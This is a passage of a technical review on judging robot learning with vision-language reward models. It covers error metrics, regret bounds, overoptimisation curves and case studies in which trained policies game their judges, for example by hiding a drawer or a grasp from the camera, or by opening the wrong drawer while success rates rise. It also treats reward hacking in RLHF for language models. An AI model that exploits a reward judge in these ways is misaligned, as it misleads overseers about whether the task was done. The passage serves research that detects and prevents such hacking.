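|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | Original | 100% | 26.1% | 87.0% |
| Can | Rewritten | 68.8% | 0% | 84.4% |
| Square nut | Original | 33.3% | 1.4% | 66.0% |
| Square nut | Rewritten | 6.7% | 0% | 53.4% |

Balanced accuracy fell on both tasks, nearly to chance for the square nut. Yet the rewritten instructions led to policies that performed better on both tasks, on average over five training runs.

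The average rates do not explain this improvement, because on average the judge separated completed from incomplete can tasks slightly better under the original instructions. A completed task was then 73.9 percentage points more likely to be rewarded than an incomplete one ($100-26.1$), compared with 68.8 points under the rewritten instructions.

The timing of the false positives probably explains this. The original judge often reported success too early, for example while the robot was still picking up the can. If it accepted every attempt that ended with the can in the air, a policy that lifted the can and stopped would receive the same reward as one that put it in the right place. Lifting is easier and the robot has to learn it first, so learning to place the can would earn no extra reward. Under the rewritten instructions, lifting alone would earn nothing and correct placement would earn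 0.688 on average.

A missed success does less damage in this example, because it slows learning but placement still receives the most reward. Missed successes would change what the policy learns if they followed a pattern. For example, if the judge never recognised a can standing at the back of its compartment, the robot would learn to put cans at the front.

The demonstrations also made missed successes less harmful to the policies. The learning algorithm in these tests starts from an imitation policy, which already completes the task some of the time. A judge that recognises one success in fifteen still gives some reward to a policy that succeeds often, but it might give none during training to a policy that almost never succeeds.

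The error rates in the table are probably too low because they come from the same three demonstrations used to choose the instructions. The incomplete clips are successful demonstrations cut short, so a false-positive rate of zero on them does not show that the judge would reject real failures such as a dropped can. The policies' performance is better evidence because an independent success check measured it. On a real arm that put a lid on a pot, the rewritten instructions also led to a higher success rate than the originals, about the same as with a reward based on the gripper's measured position.

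A low false-positive rate is not enough if the judge also misses almost every success. In the nut-assembly experiment in which predicted reward rose while the policy never completed the task, the judge's original instructions gave a false-positive rate of 5.3% and a true-positive rate of 0.6% on the demonstration clips. The judge was therefore about nine times as likely to accept an incomplete clip as a complete one, and the few rewards it gave mostly favoured stopping early.

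Demo2Reward also compared several judges on four tasks from MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark, with ten training runs for each. Policies trained with the true reward reached peak success rates of about 60% to 80%. RoboReward and RoboCLIP, a method that scores a video by its similarity to a demonstration, produced no successful policies. GVL and the plain Qwen3-VL 8B model, which only answered whether the task was complete, had some success on some tasks, but Demo2Reward did best.

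This reverses the order on RoboRewardBench, where RoboReward 8B had a clearly lower error than Qwen3-VL 8B, the model it was built from. One possible reason is that RoboReward learned from videos of real robots, while the MetaWorld tasks are simulated. Another is that RoboReward gives partial credit, whereas the other judge rewards only what it considers a success, and the learning algorithm had started from demonstrations with rewards of only 0 or 1. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, and Demo2Reward's developers chose the tasks and the set-up. But the result does show that the winner of a large benchmark can fail completely as a reward model on another kind of task.

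### How a small average error can ruin a policy

A judge with a small average error on a test set can still lead to large regret, because training can make a rare behaviour common. Regret is the difference between the true average reward of the best possible policy and that of the policy that training produces.

Suppose a robot can open a drawer with a normal pull, which works 80% of the time, and the judge gives this behaviour the correct average score of 0.8. In one of every 1,000 test attempts, the arm instead rests against the cabinet and hides the drawer from the camera. The drawer stays shut, but the judge gives a score of 0.9. All other behaviours fail, and the judge correctly gives them 0. The mean absolute error is

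$$0.001\times0.9=0.0009.$$

A policy that maximises the judge's score always hides the drawer and never opens it, so its regret is 0.8. If this behaviour occurred once in a million test attempts, the error would be a thousand times smaller, but the regret would still be 0.8.

A small error does guarantee a small regret if the test set contains enough of every behaviour. For the judge to prefer the wrong behaviour, it must overrate that behaviour, underrate the best one, or both, and these two errors together must be at least as large as the regret. If every behaviour makes up at least a share $q$ of the test set and the mean absolute error is $\delta$, then

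$$\text{regret}\le\frac{\delta}{q}.$$

With $q=0.001$, keeping the regret below 0.1 requires an error below 0.0001. Current judges have far larger errors. RoboReward 8B's error is 0.665 on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A more general calculation uses the ratio $w$ between how often a behaviour occurs under the trained policy and how often it occurs in the test data. If $e$ is the judge's error on a behaviour, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the error in the judge's average score for the trained policy:

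$$\big|\mathbb E_{\text{policy}}[e]\big|\le\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{test}}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{test}}[e^2]}.$$

The first factor depends on the trained policy, and the second is the root-mean-square error that a benchmark can measure. In the drawer example, $w$ is 1,000 for hiding the drawer and 0 for everything else, so the first factor is $\sqrt{1000}\approx31.6$. The second is 0.0285. Their product, 0.9, is exactly how much the judge overrates the policy.

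*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), a theoretical paper on training with learned rewards, derives a bound from the same two quantities. The reward model's error is amplified by the difference between the policy's behaviour and the reward model's training data. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a related result for regret. The labelled data must cover what the policy does after training on the judge, what it would have done after training on the true reward, and mixtures of the two. For the drawer, this means labelling both attempts that the judge overrates and good attempts that it underrates. If the data leave out something the trained policy does often, the bound can become arbitrarily large.

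These worst-case results explain why no error rate is low enough to guarantee a good policy unless something is known about the behaviours in the test set. They do not mean that a judge with a small error will usually train a bad policy, and the simulation study by Lee and colleagues suggests that it often will not.

### Accurate judges that teach slowly

A judge can also rank every attempt correctly and still be a poor source of rewards. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this for language models in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They define accuracy as the share of response pairs that a reward model orders correctly. Accuracy therefore depends only on the order of the scores, but the speed of learning also depends on how far apart the scores are.

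Suppose a policy chooses between two behaviours, and training follows the exact gradient of the average reward. The policy then shifts towards the better behaviour at a speed proportional to the difference between their scores. Training with a judge that scores the behaviours 0.50 and 0.51 takes 50 times as long as training with one that scores them 0.25 and 0.75, although both judges rank the behaviours perfectly.

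Multiplying all the scores by 50 would solve the problem in this example, and Razin and colleagues therefore put all their reward models on a common scale. The problem can remain even then. A judge may give very different scores to behaviours that the policy almost never shows and nearly identical scores to those that it shows all the time. The relevant quantity is the variance of the scores over the policy's own behaviour. The team proved that the time needed to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

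$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

A variance 1,000 times smaller therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. They also proved that, for a simplified policy, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong. The inaccurate model in that proof gives one good response a much higher score than all the others, so training quickly finds it.

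In one experiment, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters was trained using different reward models as judges, with a strong existing reward model as the ground truth. An artificial judge kept the true order of all responses but moved their scores closer together, which gave it an accuracy of 100% and a score variance of 0.111. Five ordinary reward models had accuracies of only 59% to 66% on the policy's own responses, but their variances were between 0.314 and 0.630. The artificial judge improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first rounds of training, one ordinary reward model also worked better than the ground truth, whose variance was 0.256.

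After one round, the increase in true reward correlated with variance at 0.83 and with a combination of variance and accuracy at 0.94. Accuracy alone correlated negatively with the increase, but mainly because the comparison included the artificial judge. The exact figures are unreliable because there were so few reward models. High variance also has a limited advantage. When training continued for long enough, the true reward levelled off earlier with the ordinary reward models and could fall, because the policy had begun to exploit their errors.

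No robot study has repeated this experiment, but the same calculation applies to a success detector. If a policy succeeds in a share $s$ of its attempts and the judge is always right, the variance of its verdicts is $s(1-s)$. This is 0.25 for a policy that succeeds half the time, 0.0475 at 5% and zero for a policy that never succeeds. A progress score can still give different scores to that policy's failed attempts. The success detector may therefore be a better reward model than the progress score for a strong policy but a worse one for a weak policy. In Razin and colleagues' experiments with language models, the reward model that produced the best result also depended on the starting policy.

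Their experiment also shows that the choice of test data can change which reward model looks better. One reward model, trained only on responses from the policy it would later reward, ordered 66.0% of that policy's responses correctly but only 63.0% of those in a general dataset. Another, trained only on the general dataset, scored 58.7% and 76.2% respectively. The second model would score much higher on a benchmark built from the general dataset, but reward models with this profile were poor at training policies and tended to lead to reward hacking. Results on the 250 rollouts in *The Right Kind of Wrong* could mislead in the same way, because all the rollouts came from policies that the judges were not used to train.

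## How robustness to reward hacking is tested

A judge can agree well with human labels on recorded attempts and still make errors that a policy learns to exploit during training. The most direct test for such errors is to train a policy on the judge's scores and check whether the policy's true success rate rises with those scores.

### A definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write $J_{\text{judge}}(\pi)$ for the average total reward that policy $\pi$ receives from the judge and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for its average total true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

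$$J_{\text{judge}}(\pi)<J_{\text{judge}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

The rewards are unhackable if the set of policies contains no pair $\pi$, $\pi'$ for which moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the score but makes the robot perform worse.

In one example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a robot with a higher score never cleans fewer rooms than one with a lower score. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because a robot that cleans just the attic scores 1, while a robot that cleans both other rooms scores 0.

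Very few rewards meet this standard. Skalse and colleagues proved that when the set contains every possible policy, including those that act at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. A learned judge is unlikely to rank all policies correctly, and a policy can't learn from a constant score. Almost every useful judge is therefore hackable in principle, and an experiment can only show whether a policy learns to exploit it in a particular training run. Useful unhackable rewards exist for finite sets of policies, so restricting what a policy can do may help.

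*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a starting policy. The judge's scores must correlate with the true reward on that policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs if optimising the scores produces a policy with less true reward than the starting one. This excludes judges whose scores were unrelated to the task from the start, and training that gave mediocre results without making the policy worse. The definition suits policies that already have some skill, because a policy that starts with random movements almost never succeeds and can hardly get worse. Experiments that train from scratch therefore need a looser criterion, such as a high score with little true success.

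### Noise, failed learning and unclear instructions

Random noise in a judge's scores makes training less effective, but it does not by itself reward bad behaviour. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through a case in which the score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for high scores then partly selects for lucky noise, and the true reward rises by only a share

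$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true reward})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

of the rise in score. If the variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. Under these assumptions the true reward never falls as the score rises, so a fall suggests that the judge systematically overrates some behaviour.

A policy that has learned nothing may also fail at the task, but its score stays low. This may be because the judge gives every attempt the same score or because the learning algorithm is faulty. In either case, the policy has not raised its score by exploiting the judge's errors.

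An unclear instruction can produce results that look like reward hacking even when the judge is not at fault. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) included a task with the instruction "Push the can near the cube" and counted an attempt as a success if the can ended within 1 cm of the cube. Full marks for a can 3 cm away would be reasonable under that instruction, but a policy trained on those scores might score highly and have a true success rate of zero. The remedy would be to rewrite the instruction. Before concluding that the judge is at fault, an experimenter should check whether a person who read only the instruction would have rejected the same attempts.

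### The hand that appeared to grasp

An early robot example of reward hacking comes from research on learning from human preferences. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and a policy trained on its output. OpenAI's post on the same research, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. The team dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

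The reward model may have predicted the human labels perfectly in this case, because the people were fooled too. Gao and colleagues use the example to separate a reward model's errors from a mismatch between the labels and what people want. An agreement test with the same people and camera view would have missed the problem. Checking in a simulator whether the hand touched the object would have revealed it.

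Christiano and colleagues also tested a reward model that learned only from comparisons made at the start of training. The policy later reached situations that those comparisons did not cover. In the video game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. Collecting new comparisons during training worked better. The usual test for reward hacking leaves the judge unchanged so that any errors the policy could exploit are not corrected.

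### Training against a frozen judge

The experimenter keeps the judge fixed, trains a policy on its scores and saves the policy at regular intervals. Each saved policy then makes a series of attempts. The judge's scores on these attempts give the perceived success, and a check that neither the judge nor the policy can access gives the true success. Plotting both over training shows whether and when they diverge. Luo and colleagues also ran the usual control, training a policy on true rewards from the simulator's own success signal.

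| Perceived success | True success | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The judge was good enough for this training run |
| Low | Low | The scores gave too little guidance, or the algorithm failed |
| High | Low | The policy exploited the judge's errors |
| Low | High | The judge underrated successes but still favoured them |

When perceived and true success are both high, the judge has passed only this test. With longer training, the policy might still find an exploit. A growing share of the remaining failures might also involve the wrong object, which an overall success rate does not show. When perceived success is low and true success is high, the judge is a bad measure of the policy but was a useful reward model. This could happen with a strict judge that gives 0.3 to a success and 0.1 to a failure.

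High perceived success with low true success can arise in two ways, and having the judge score a few successful demonstrations helps to distinguish them. If the trained policy scores higher than the demonstrations, the judge is rewarding the wrong behaviour more, and further training will not help. The two are then a hackable pair in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. If the demonstrations score higher, the judge ranks the two correctly, but the policy has settled on a wrong behaviour that also scores well. Better exploration might then be enough. The failed nut-assembly run in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* is probably the first case, because its judge accepted completed clips less often than incomplete ones.

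The gap between the curves can be misleading if the experimenter looks only at its size. For a judge that returns success or failure and a policy with true success rate $s$,

$$\text{perceived}-\text{true}=\text{FPR}\,(1-s)-(1-\text{TPR})\,s,$$

where FPR and TPR are the false-positive and true-positive rates. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 10% of failures and wrongly rejects 10% of successes throughout training. It overrates a policy with 5% true success by 9 percentage points and underrates one with 90% true success by 8 points. The gap has changed sign although the judge's error rates have not changed. At 50% true success, the two kinds of error cancel and the gap is zero, which would also be true if both error rates were 40%. It is therefore worth plotting the false-positive rate as well. If it rises while the judge stays the same, training is producing failures that look more like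 successes to the judge.

### SOLE-R1 as the only source of reward

Schroeder and colleagues trained policies on 40 manipulation tasks in four simulators and on real Franka arms. Every policy started with random movements and had a judge's scores as its only reward, with no demonstrations, true rewards or success labels. Its inputs were two camera views and the position of its arm. This test is demanding because a random policy spends most of its time in situations that look nothing like a competent attempt.

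The team's own judge, SOLE-R1, is a version of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL. At each step, it writes a short explanation of what has changed in the images and then gives a progress score from −100 to 100. Its training data included simulated demonstrations with random movements inserted at various points. Some of these demonstrations ended in failure, while others recovered. For real videos, the team created setbacks by playing short sections backwards.

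Policies trained with SOLE-R1 as the judge succeeded in at least half of their attempts on 24 tasks, compared with 7 tasks for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini. Policies trained with judges that do not reason in words almost never succeeded, except in the Meta-World simulator, where those trained with Robometer, RoboReward and ReWiND had success rates above 40% on four tasks.

The difference between 24 and 7 is large, but an attempt counted as a success if the robot met the condition at any moment, even if it lifted a cube briefly and then dropped it. The simulated results are averages over three training runs, while each real task had one run and typically ten test attempts. Five successes in ten attempts give a 95% Wilson interval of 24% to 76%, so the real-robot results are imprecise.

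The judges also had different inputs. SOLE-R1 saw an external view and a wrist view from the first, previous and current moments. GPT-5 and Gemini saw only the external view from the previous and current moments, because this worked best for them in a trial on ten simple tasks. Each judge also received its own previous estimate, so one mistaken jump in estimated progress could affect later scores. SOLE-R1's developers prepared it for this by leaving out the previous estimate in 30% of its training examples. GPT-5 and Gemini, both models from 2025, had no comparable training.

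To find out why policies failed, Schroeder and colleagues plotted perceived against true success for each task. They measured perceived success by averaging the judge's highest progress score from each attempt, and true success by doing the same with the simulator's or experimenter's reward. For most tasks that SOLE-R1 failed to teach, both were low. Many failures with GPT-5 and Gemini had high perceived success but almost no true success, so the policies had learned to exploit the judges.

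Using the highest score in each attempt exaggerates perceived success somewhat. If a robot makes no progress during 20 steps, and the judge's estimates vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest estimate will average about 19 points. This effect is far too small to explain scores close to 100, but it means that a small gap between perceived and true success is not evidence of hacking.

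The failures with low perceived success show that a judge can resist reward hacking and still provide a poor training signal. On many of these tasks, SOLE-R1's scores correlated only weakly with true progress. The robots hovered near an object, tapped a handle repeatedly or grasped the same object again, and the scores did little to steer them towards other behaviour.

The team also reviewed 100 rollouts by hand and assigned each failure to one main type of error. The table gives the share of each type for four judges.

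| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Could not tell the object's state from the views | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Relied on signs that usually accompany success | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Saw a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

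Because the 100 rollouts were spread over several judges, differences of a few percentage points mean little. The contrast in falsely reported successes is more convincing. GPT-5 and the Gemini models often scored a hidden object as lifted, or a gripper close to an object as grasping it. A policy could raise its score by moving objects or its wrist camera into a suitable position, much as the simulated hand had done in 2017. SOLE-R1 also gave some credit for a gripper near a handle, but these scores usually stayed moderate. When the images did not show whether an object was properly grasped, it tended to give a low score. This made it harder to exploit, but it also denied policies reward for near misses they needed to learn from.

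Three further experiments each removed one part of SOLE-R1's training. Without the written explanations, its scores became flatter and noisier, and more policies failed while also receiving low scores. Removing the general training on spatial relations and differences between images led to more hacking. So did removing the simulated failures that contained random movements, even though the team kept the reversed videos. Policies then learned to hover near the target or hide the failure from the camera.

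That result helps answer whether artificial failures prepare a judge for real ones, which RoboRewardBench did not settle. Unlike reversed videos, random movements in a simulator produce physically realistic failures, such as an object slipping out of the gripper. SOLE-R1's results suggest that these realistic failures offer more protection against reward hacking during training. The tests used the same judge architecture and learning algorithm, so the comparison is fairly direct.

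### Overoptimisation curves

An overoptimisation curve shows how the true reward changes as optimisation against a judge continues. The true reward typically rises, peaks and then falls, while the judge's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues measured such curves for language models. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences between pairs of responses, then optimised against the smaller models' scores. At every stage, they used the large model to measure the "true" reward.

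The team optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks the best. To measure how far optimisation had moved the policy from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With $d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the change in true reward closely followed

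$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on both the optimisation method and the reward model. For best-of-$n$, the true reward peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. A higher $\beta$ means an earlier peak. In the experiments, larger reward models had a lower $\beta$, and more training data also reduced the damage from overoptimisation. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise noticeably more.

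Researchers can use these curves to compare judges with similar accuracy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between the accuracy of reward models and the performance of the policies they trained, and concluded that accuracy alone may not capture overoptimisation. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, recommend using the degree of overoptimisation as a tool for designing benchmarks, but not as the final goal. Low overoptimisation alone does not make a judge useful, because a judge that gives every behaviour the same score cannot be overoptimised, but no policy can learn from it.

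Average rewards can also hide the start of reward hacking. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that comparing two reward models by their average scores misses disagreements about the highest-scoring outputs, which influence training the most. The paper therefore compares the models' full score distributions every 300 training steps. A simpler version for robots would be to inspect the top few percent of attempts at each stage.

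All these studies concern language models. A robot acts over many steps, and each action changes what it can do next, so the formulas may not fit robot training. The rise and later fall of the true reward also occurs outside language models, and Skalse and colleagues cite examples from games and other simulated environments. In some of them, the true reward collapsed suddenly, so an experiment that ended shortly before the collapse would have shown no sign of it.

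### Why a pass depends on optimisation pressure

A judge that passes one hacking test may fail another that searches harder. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with a policy that has five possible outputs. The best output has a true reward of 0.9 and a score of 0.8. A rare output, with a starting probability of 0.5%, has a true reward of 0.1 but the highest score, 1.0. The table gives the averages for best-of-$n$ selection, calculated from the paper's numbers.

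| Outputs to choose from ($n$) | Judge's score | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

This judge would pass a test with eight outputs but fail one with 1,000. The result also depends on the type of optimiser. A more restricted optimiser in the paper ended with a true reward of 0.60 because it could not concentrate on the rare output. With a different judge, which overrated the most common output, the restricted optimiser produced a true reward of 0.04. Restricting the search therefore helps only if it excludes the outputs that the judge scores wrongly.

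The number of attempts matters because a policy can only learn from an exploit that it has tried. If an exploit occurs by chance in one of every 1,000 attempts, a run of 150 attempts has a 14% chance of containing it, and a run of 5,000 has a chance of over 99%. A short test on a real robot can therefore miss an error that a long simulation would almost certainly find. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds that the point at which true reward begins to fall must also depend on how many comparisons trained the reward model. An amount of policy training that is safe with one version of a judge may be too much with a version trained on fewer comparisons.

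Optimisation pressure is difficult to compare across experiments. KL divergence is a good way to track it for a single optimiser, but Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs much more divergence than best-of-$n$ to achieve the same gain. Some changes in behaviour increase the divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, targeted change can have a large effect. In their experiments, a penalty for moving away from the starting policy helped no more than stopping earlier would have, although they suspected that this depended on the settings. A robot study should at least report the algorithm, the number of attempts, any such penalty and what the policy was free to change.

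Luo and colleagues varied that freedom. In one set-up, training could change all 251.7 million parameters of the network that generates the robot's movements. In the other, the network stayed frozen and training could only change which of 24 fixed noise sequences it was fed. As with DSRL, this only selects among existing movements. If the choice starts out uniform, the KL divergence is at most $\ln 24\approx3.2$ per choice, reached when the same sequence is always chosen.

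Learning from scratch and steering a frozen policy can therefore expose different errors in the judge. A robot running a random policy may wave its arm in front of the camera or push objects into odd positions, and training can reinforce such behaviour if the judge rewards it. A pretrained policy seldom produces this behaviour, so steering is unlikely to find that kind of exploit. But a pretrained policy does reach the later stages of a task, where the judge has to distinguish an object that is nearly in place from one that is fully in place. A policy that never grasps the object would not test that distinction.

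In Schroeder and colleagues' experiments, policies trained from scratch with Robometer or RoboReward learned almost nothing outside Meta-World. Yet both judges had clearly improved pretrained policies on real arms when DSRL used their rewards to steer the policies. The experiments used different tasks and reward formulas, so the starting policy is only one possible reason for the difference. SOLE-R1 also helped to steer a pretrained policy in a cluttered scene with an ambiguous instruction, where a plain success reward had failed entirely. Success rose from 2% to a median of 12%, which is a real improvement but much weaker than many of the results from scratch.

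### The cost of independent ground truth

The true success rate must come from information that the judge does not use. If it comes from a second VLM given the same video, that VLM may make the same mistake as the first, and the judge's score and the measured success rate will both rise. A simulator avoids this because it records positions and contacts directly. Its success checks still need testing against human labels, as the errors in RoboCasa365's checks showed.

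On a real robot, someone has to measure the outcome. For the drawer tasks, Schroeder and colleagues marked the required positions with tape. People reset the scene by hand. At about 1,500 actions per hour and 20 actions per attempt, a two-hour run with SOLE-R1 contained about 150 attempts. Runs with GPT-5 or Gemini took up to five hours because these models needed more than twice as long to score the videos.

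A full curve requires more attempts. Testing ten saved policies 20 times each takes 200 attempts per training run. *AutoEval* describes an evaluation of OpenVLA that took about 2.4 minutes per attempt, and at that rate 200 would take eight hours. Testing several judges and tasks, and repeating the training runs, would multiply this time. Alternatively, the person who resets the scene could record the outcome of each training attempt, which requires no extra attempts, as long as the record is kept out of the training process. Because the robot varies its actions randomly to explore during training, these outcomes describe the saved policies less precisely, but they would reveal a growing number of false successes while training is still going on.

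Another way to save time is to train in simulation and use the real robot only for the final test. Luo and colleagues did this with 120 real trials for each of four conditions, which would take about 19 hours at the same rate. This kind of test can show whether an exploit learned in simulation also appears on hardware, but it can't find exploits that depend on real camera images, such as a reflection that the judge mistakes for an open drawer, because the policy couldn't learn them in simulation.

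## When accuracy and task success both hide a growing failure

Even when a judge separates successes from failures well and a policy trained on its scores succeeds more often, the policy can also learn to act on the wrong object. In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues showed this with two judges in simulation and confirmed it for one of them on a real robot. They also found a rule that predicts the problem from rollouts of the untrained policy.

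### Success and wrong-object failures rise together

The robot faces a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open, and the instruction is "open the middle drawer". A rollout is a success if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. It is a wrong-object failure if the task fails and the robot pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The rest are other failures, most of which make little progress. The simulator's record of the drawer positions, which the judge never receives, determines the category.

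The starting policy, trained only on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test rollouts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Each training run then used 5,040 new rollouts, with Robometer's estimated probability of success at the last frame as the only reward. For comparison, the team also trained policies on the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened.

The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points. The last column covers every rollout, successful or not, in which the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out.

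| Source of reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures | Upper drawer pulled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |

The 95% interval for the 1.6-point increase under the simulator's reward includes zero, while the interval for the increase under Robometer does not. All five Robometer runs increased wrong-object failures more than any of the five simulator runs did. If the source of reward made no difference, the chance of complete separation in either direction would be 2 in 252, or about 0.008. Three further runs with each reward showed the same pattern.

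The success rate rose from 17% to 27%, which on its own would have suggested that training was working. Over all eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10.0 points, but in about half of the additional successes the robot also pulled out the upper drawer. Successes in which the robot left the upper drawer alone rose by only 4.8 points, compared with 10.8 points under the simulator's reward.

The published recipe, which ends an attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6, had produced no false successes on the dish rack. On a separate set of drawer rollouts, the same threshold accepted 89% of wrong-object failures and only 73% of successes. A judge that reliably rejects the wrong object in one scene can therefore fail to do so in another.

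Luo and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the policies trained on Robometer had simply changed more than those trained on the simulator's reward, because both ended about equally far from the starting policy. The result also held when the threshold for a wrong-object failure was varied from 5 to 50 mm. A different starting policy, on a second drawer layout, gave a smaller effect in the same direction. Training on Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8 points, while training on the simulator's reward raised success by 13.3 points and did not increase wrong-object failures.

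The team then ran the policies on a Franka arm without further training, in a physical copy of the simulated scene.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on simulator's reward | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |

Each rate comes from 120 trials, which for the trained policies means 40 trials from each of three training runs. The rate of wrong-object failures was 14.2 percentage points higher for the Robometer policies than for the policies trained on the simulator's reward, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 points. The size of the effect on hardware is therefore uncertain, but its direction is fairly clear. All three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any other policy.

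### Why AUROC looked good

Before training, Robometer's AUROC on the starting policy's rollouts was 0.850, which would usually count as good. Because AUROC averages over failures, each kind of failure counts in proportion to how common it is. If wrong-object failures make up a share $w$ of all failures, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{all}}=w\cdot\text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong object}}+(1-w)\cdot\text{AUROC}_{\text{other}}.$$

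Each term on the right compares the successes with only one kind of failure. The starting policy failed 424 times, and 72 of those failures involved the wrong drawer, so $w$ is 0.17. Robometer's AUROC was 0.539 against wrong-object failures, barely better than guessing, and 0.914 against the rest:

$$0.17\times0.539+0.83\times0.914=0.850.$$

With these numbers, the overall AUROC could hardly have revealed the problem. It would still have been 0.76 if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, and 0.93 if it had scored them all below every success.

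On the second drawer layout, Robometer scored wrong-object failures above successes more often than not. Across 20,992 rollouts from the starting policy and ten training runs, its AUROC for separating successes from wrong-object failures was 0.372, although its overall AUROC was 0.813. Thirteen of the 16 rollouts it scored highest were wrong-object failures.

To find out what Robometer had missed, Luo and colleagues scored the same videos again with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", every type of rollout scored below 0.02 on average, so the judge did take the requested action into account. But with "open the top drawer", rollouts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.747, higher than the 0.602 for those that had opened the top one. RoboReward 8B made the same mistake, though its two averages differed only slightly. Both judges responded to the kind of task but not to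 which drawer the instruction named.

Robometer's training included videos paired with the wrong instruction. For half of these pairs, Liang and colleagues took the video and the instruction from the same dataset, so that the model could not rely on differences between datasets. But two tasks from the same dataset can differ in the action or the type of object, and when they do, a model can reject the mismatch without learning to tell one drawer from another. Luo and colleagues recommend training examples that show the same action on another object in the same scene. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) creates such examples by editing images so that the gripper is approaching or holding the wrong object.

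The problem also occurs with objects other than drawers, even when they don't look alike. In an example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), the instruction was to put an onion in a big pot, but the robot left the onion on the table and moved an egg to the pot. The correct score was 1 out of 5. RoboReward 8B and the general-purpose model it was built from both gave a 5, and RoboReward 4B gave a 4. This is one selected example, so it doesn't show how common the error is.

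### The KL penalty and the reweighting rule

Robometer scored successes slightly above wrong-object failures on the first drawer layout, so it may seem odd that training increased both. The reason is easiest to see in a form of reinforcement learning that penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. The usual measure of that distance is the KL divergence. If $\pi_0(\tau)$ is the probability that the starting policy produces rollout $\tau$, and $\pi(\tau)$ is the probability under the new policy, then

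$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}.$$

This is zero if the two policies behave identically, and it becomes large if the new policy often does things that the old one almost never did. Training with a KL penalty maximises

$$\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\,r(\tau)-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the judge's score and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. A large $\beta$ means weak optimisation. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, this is the most popular way to stop a model from changing too much in pursuit of a learned reward.

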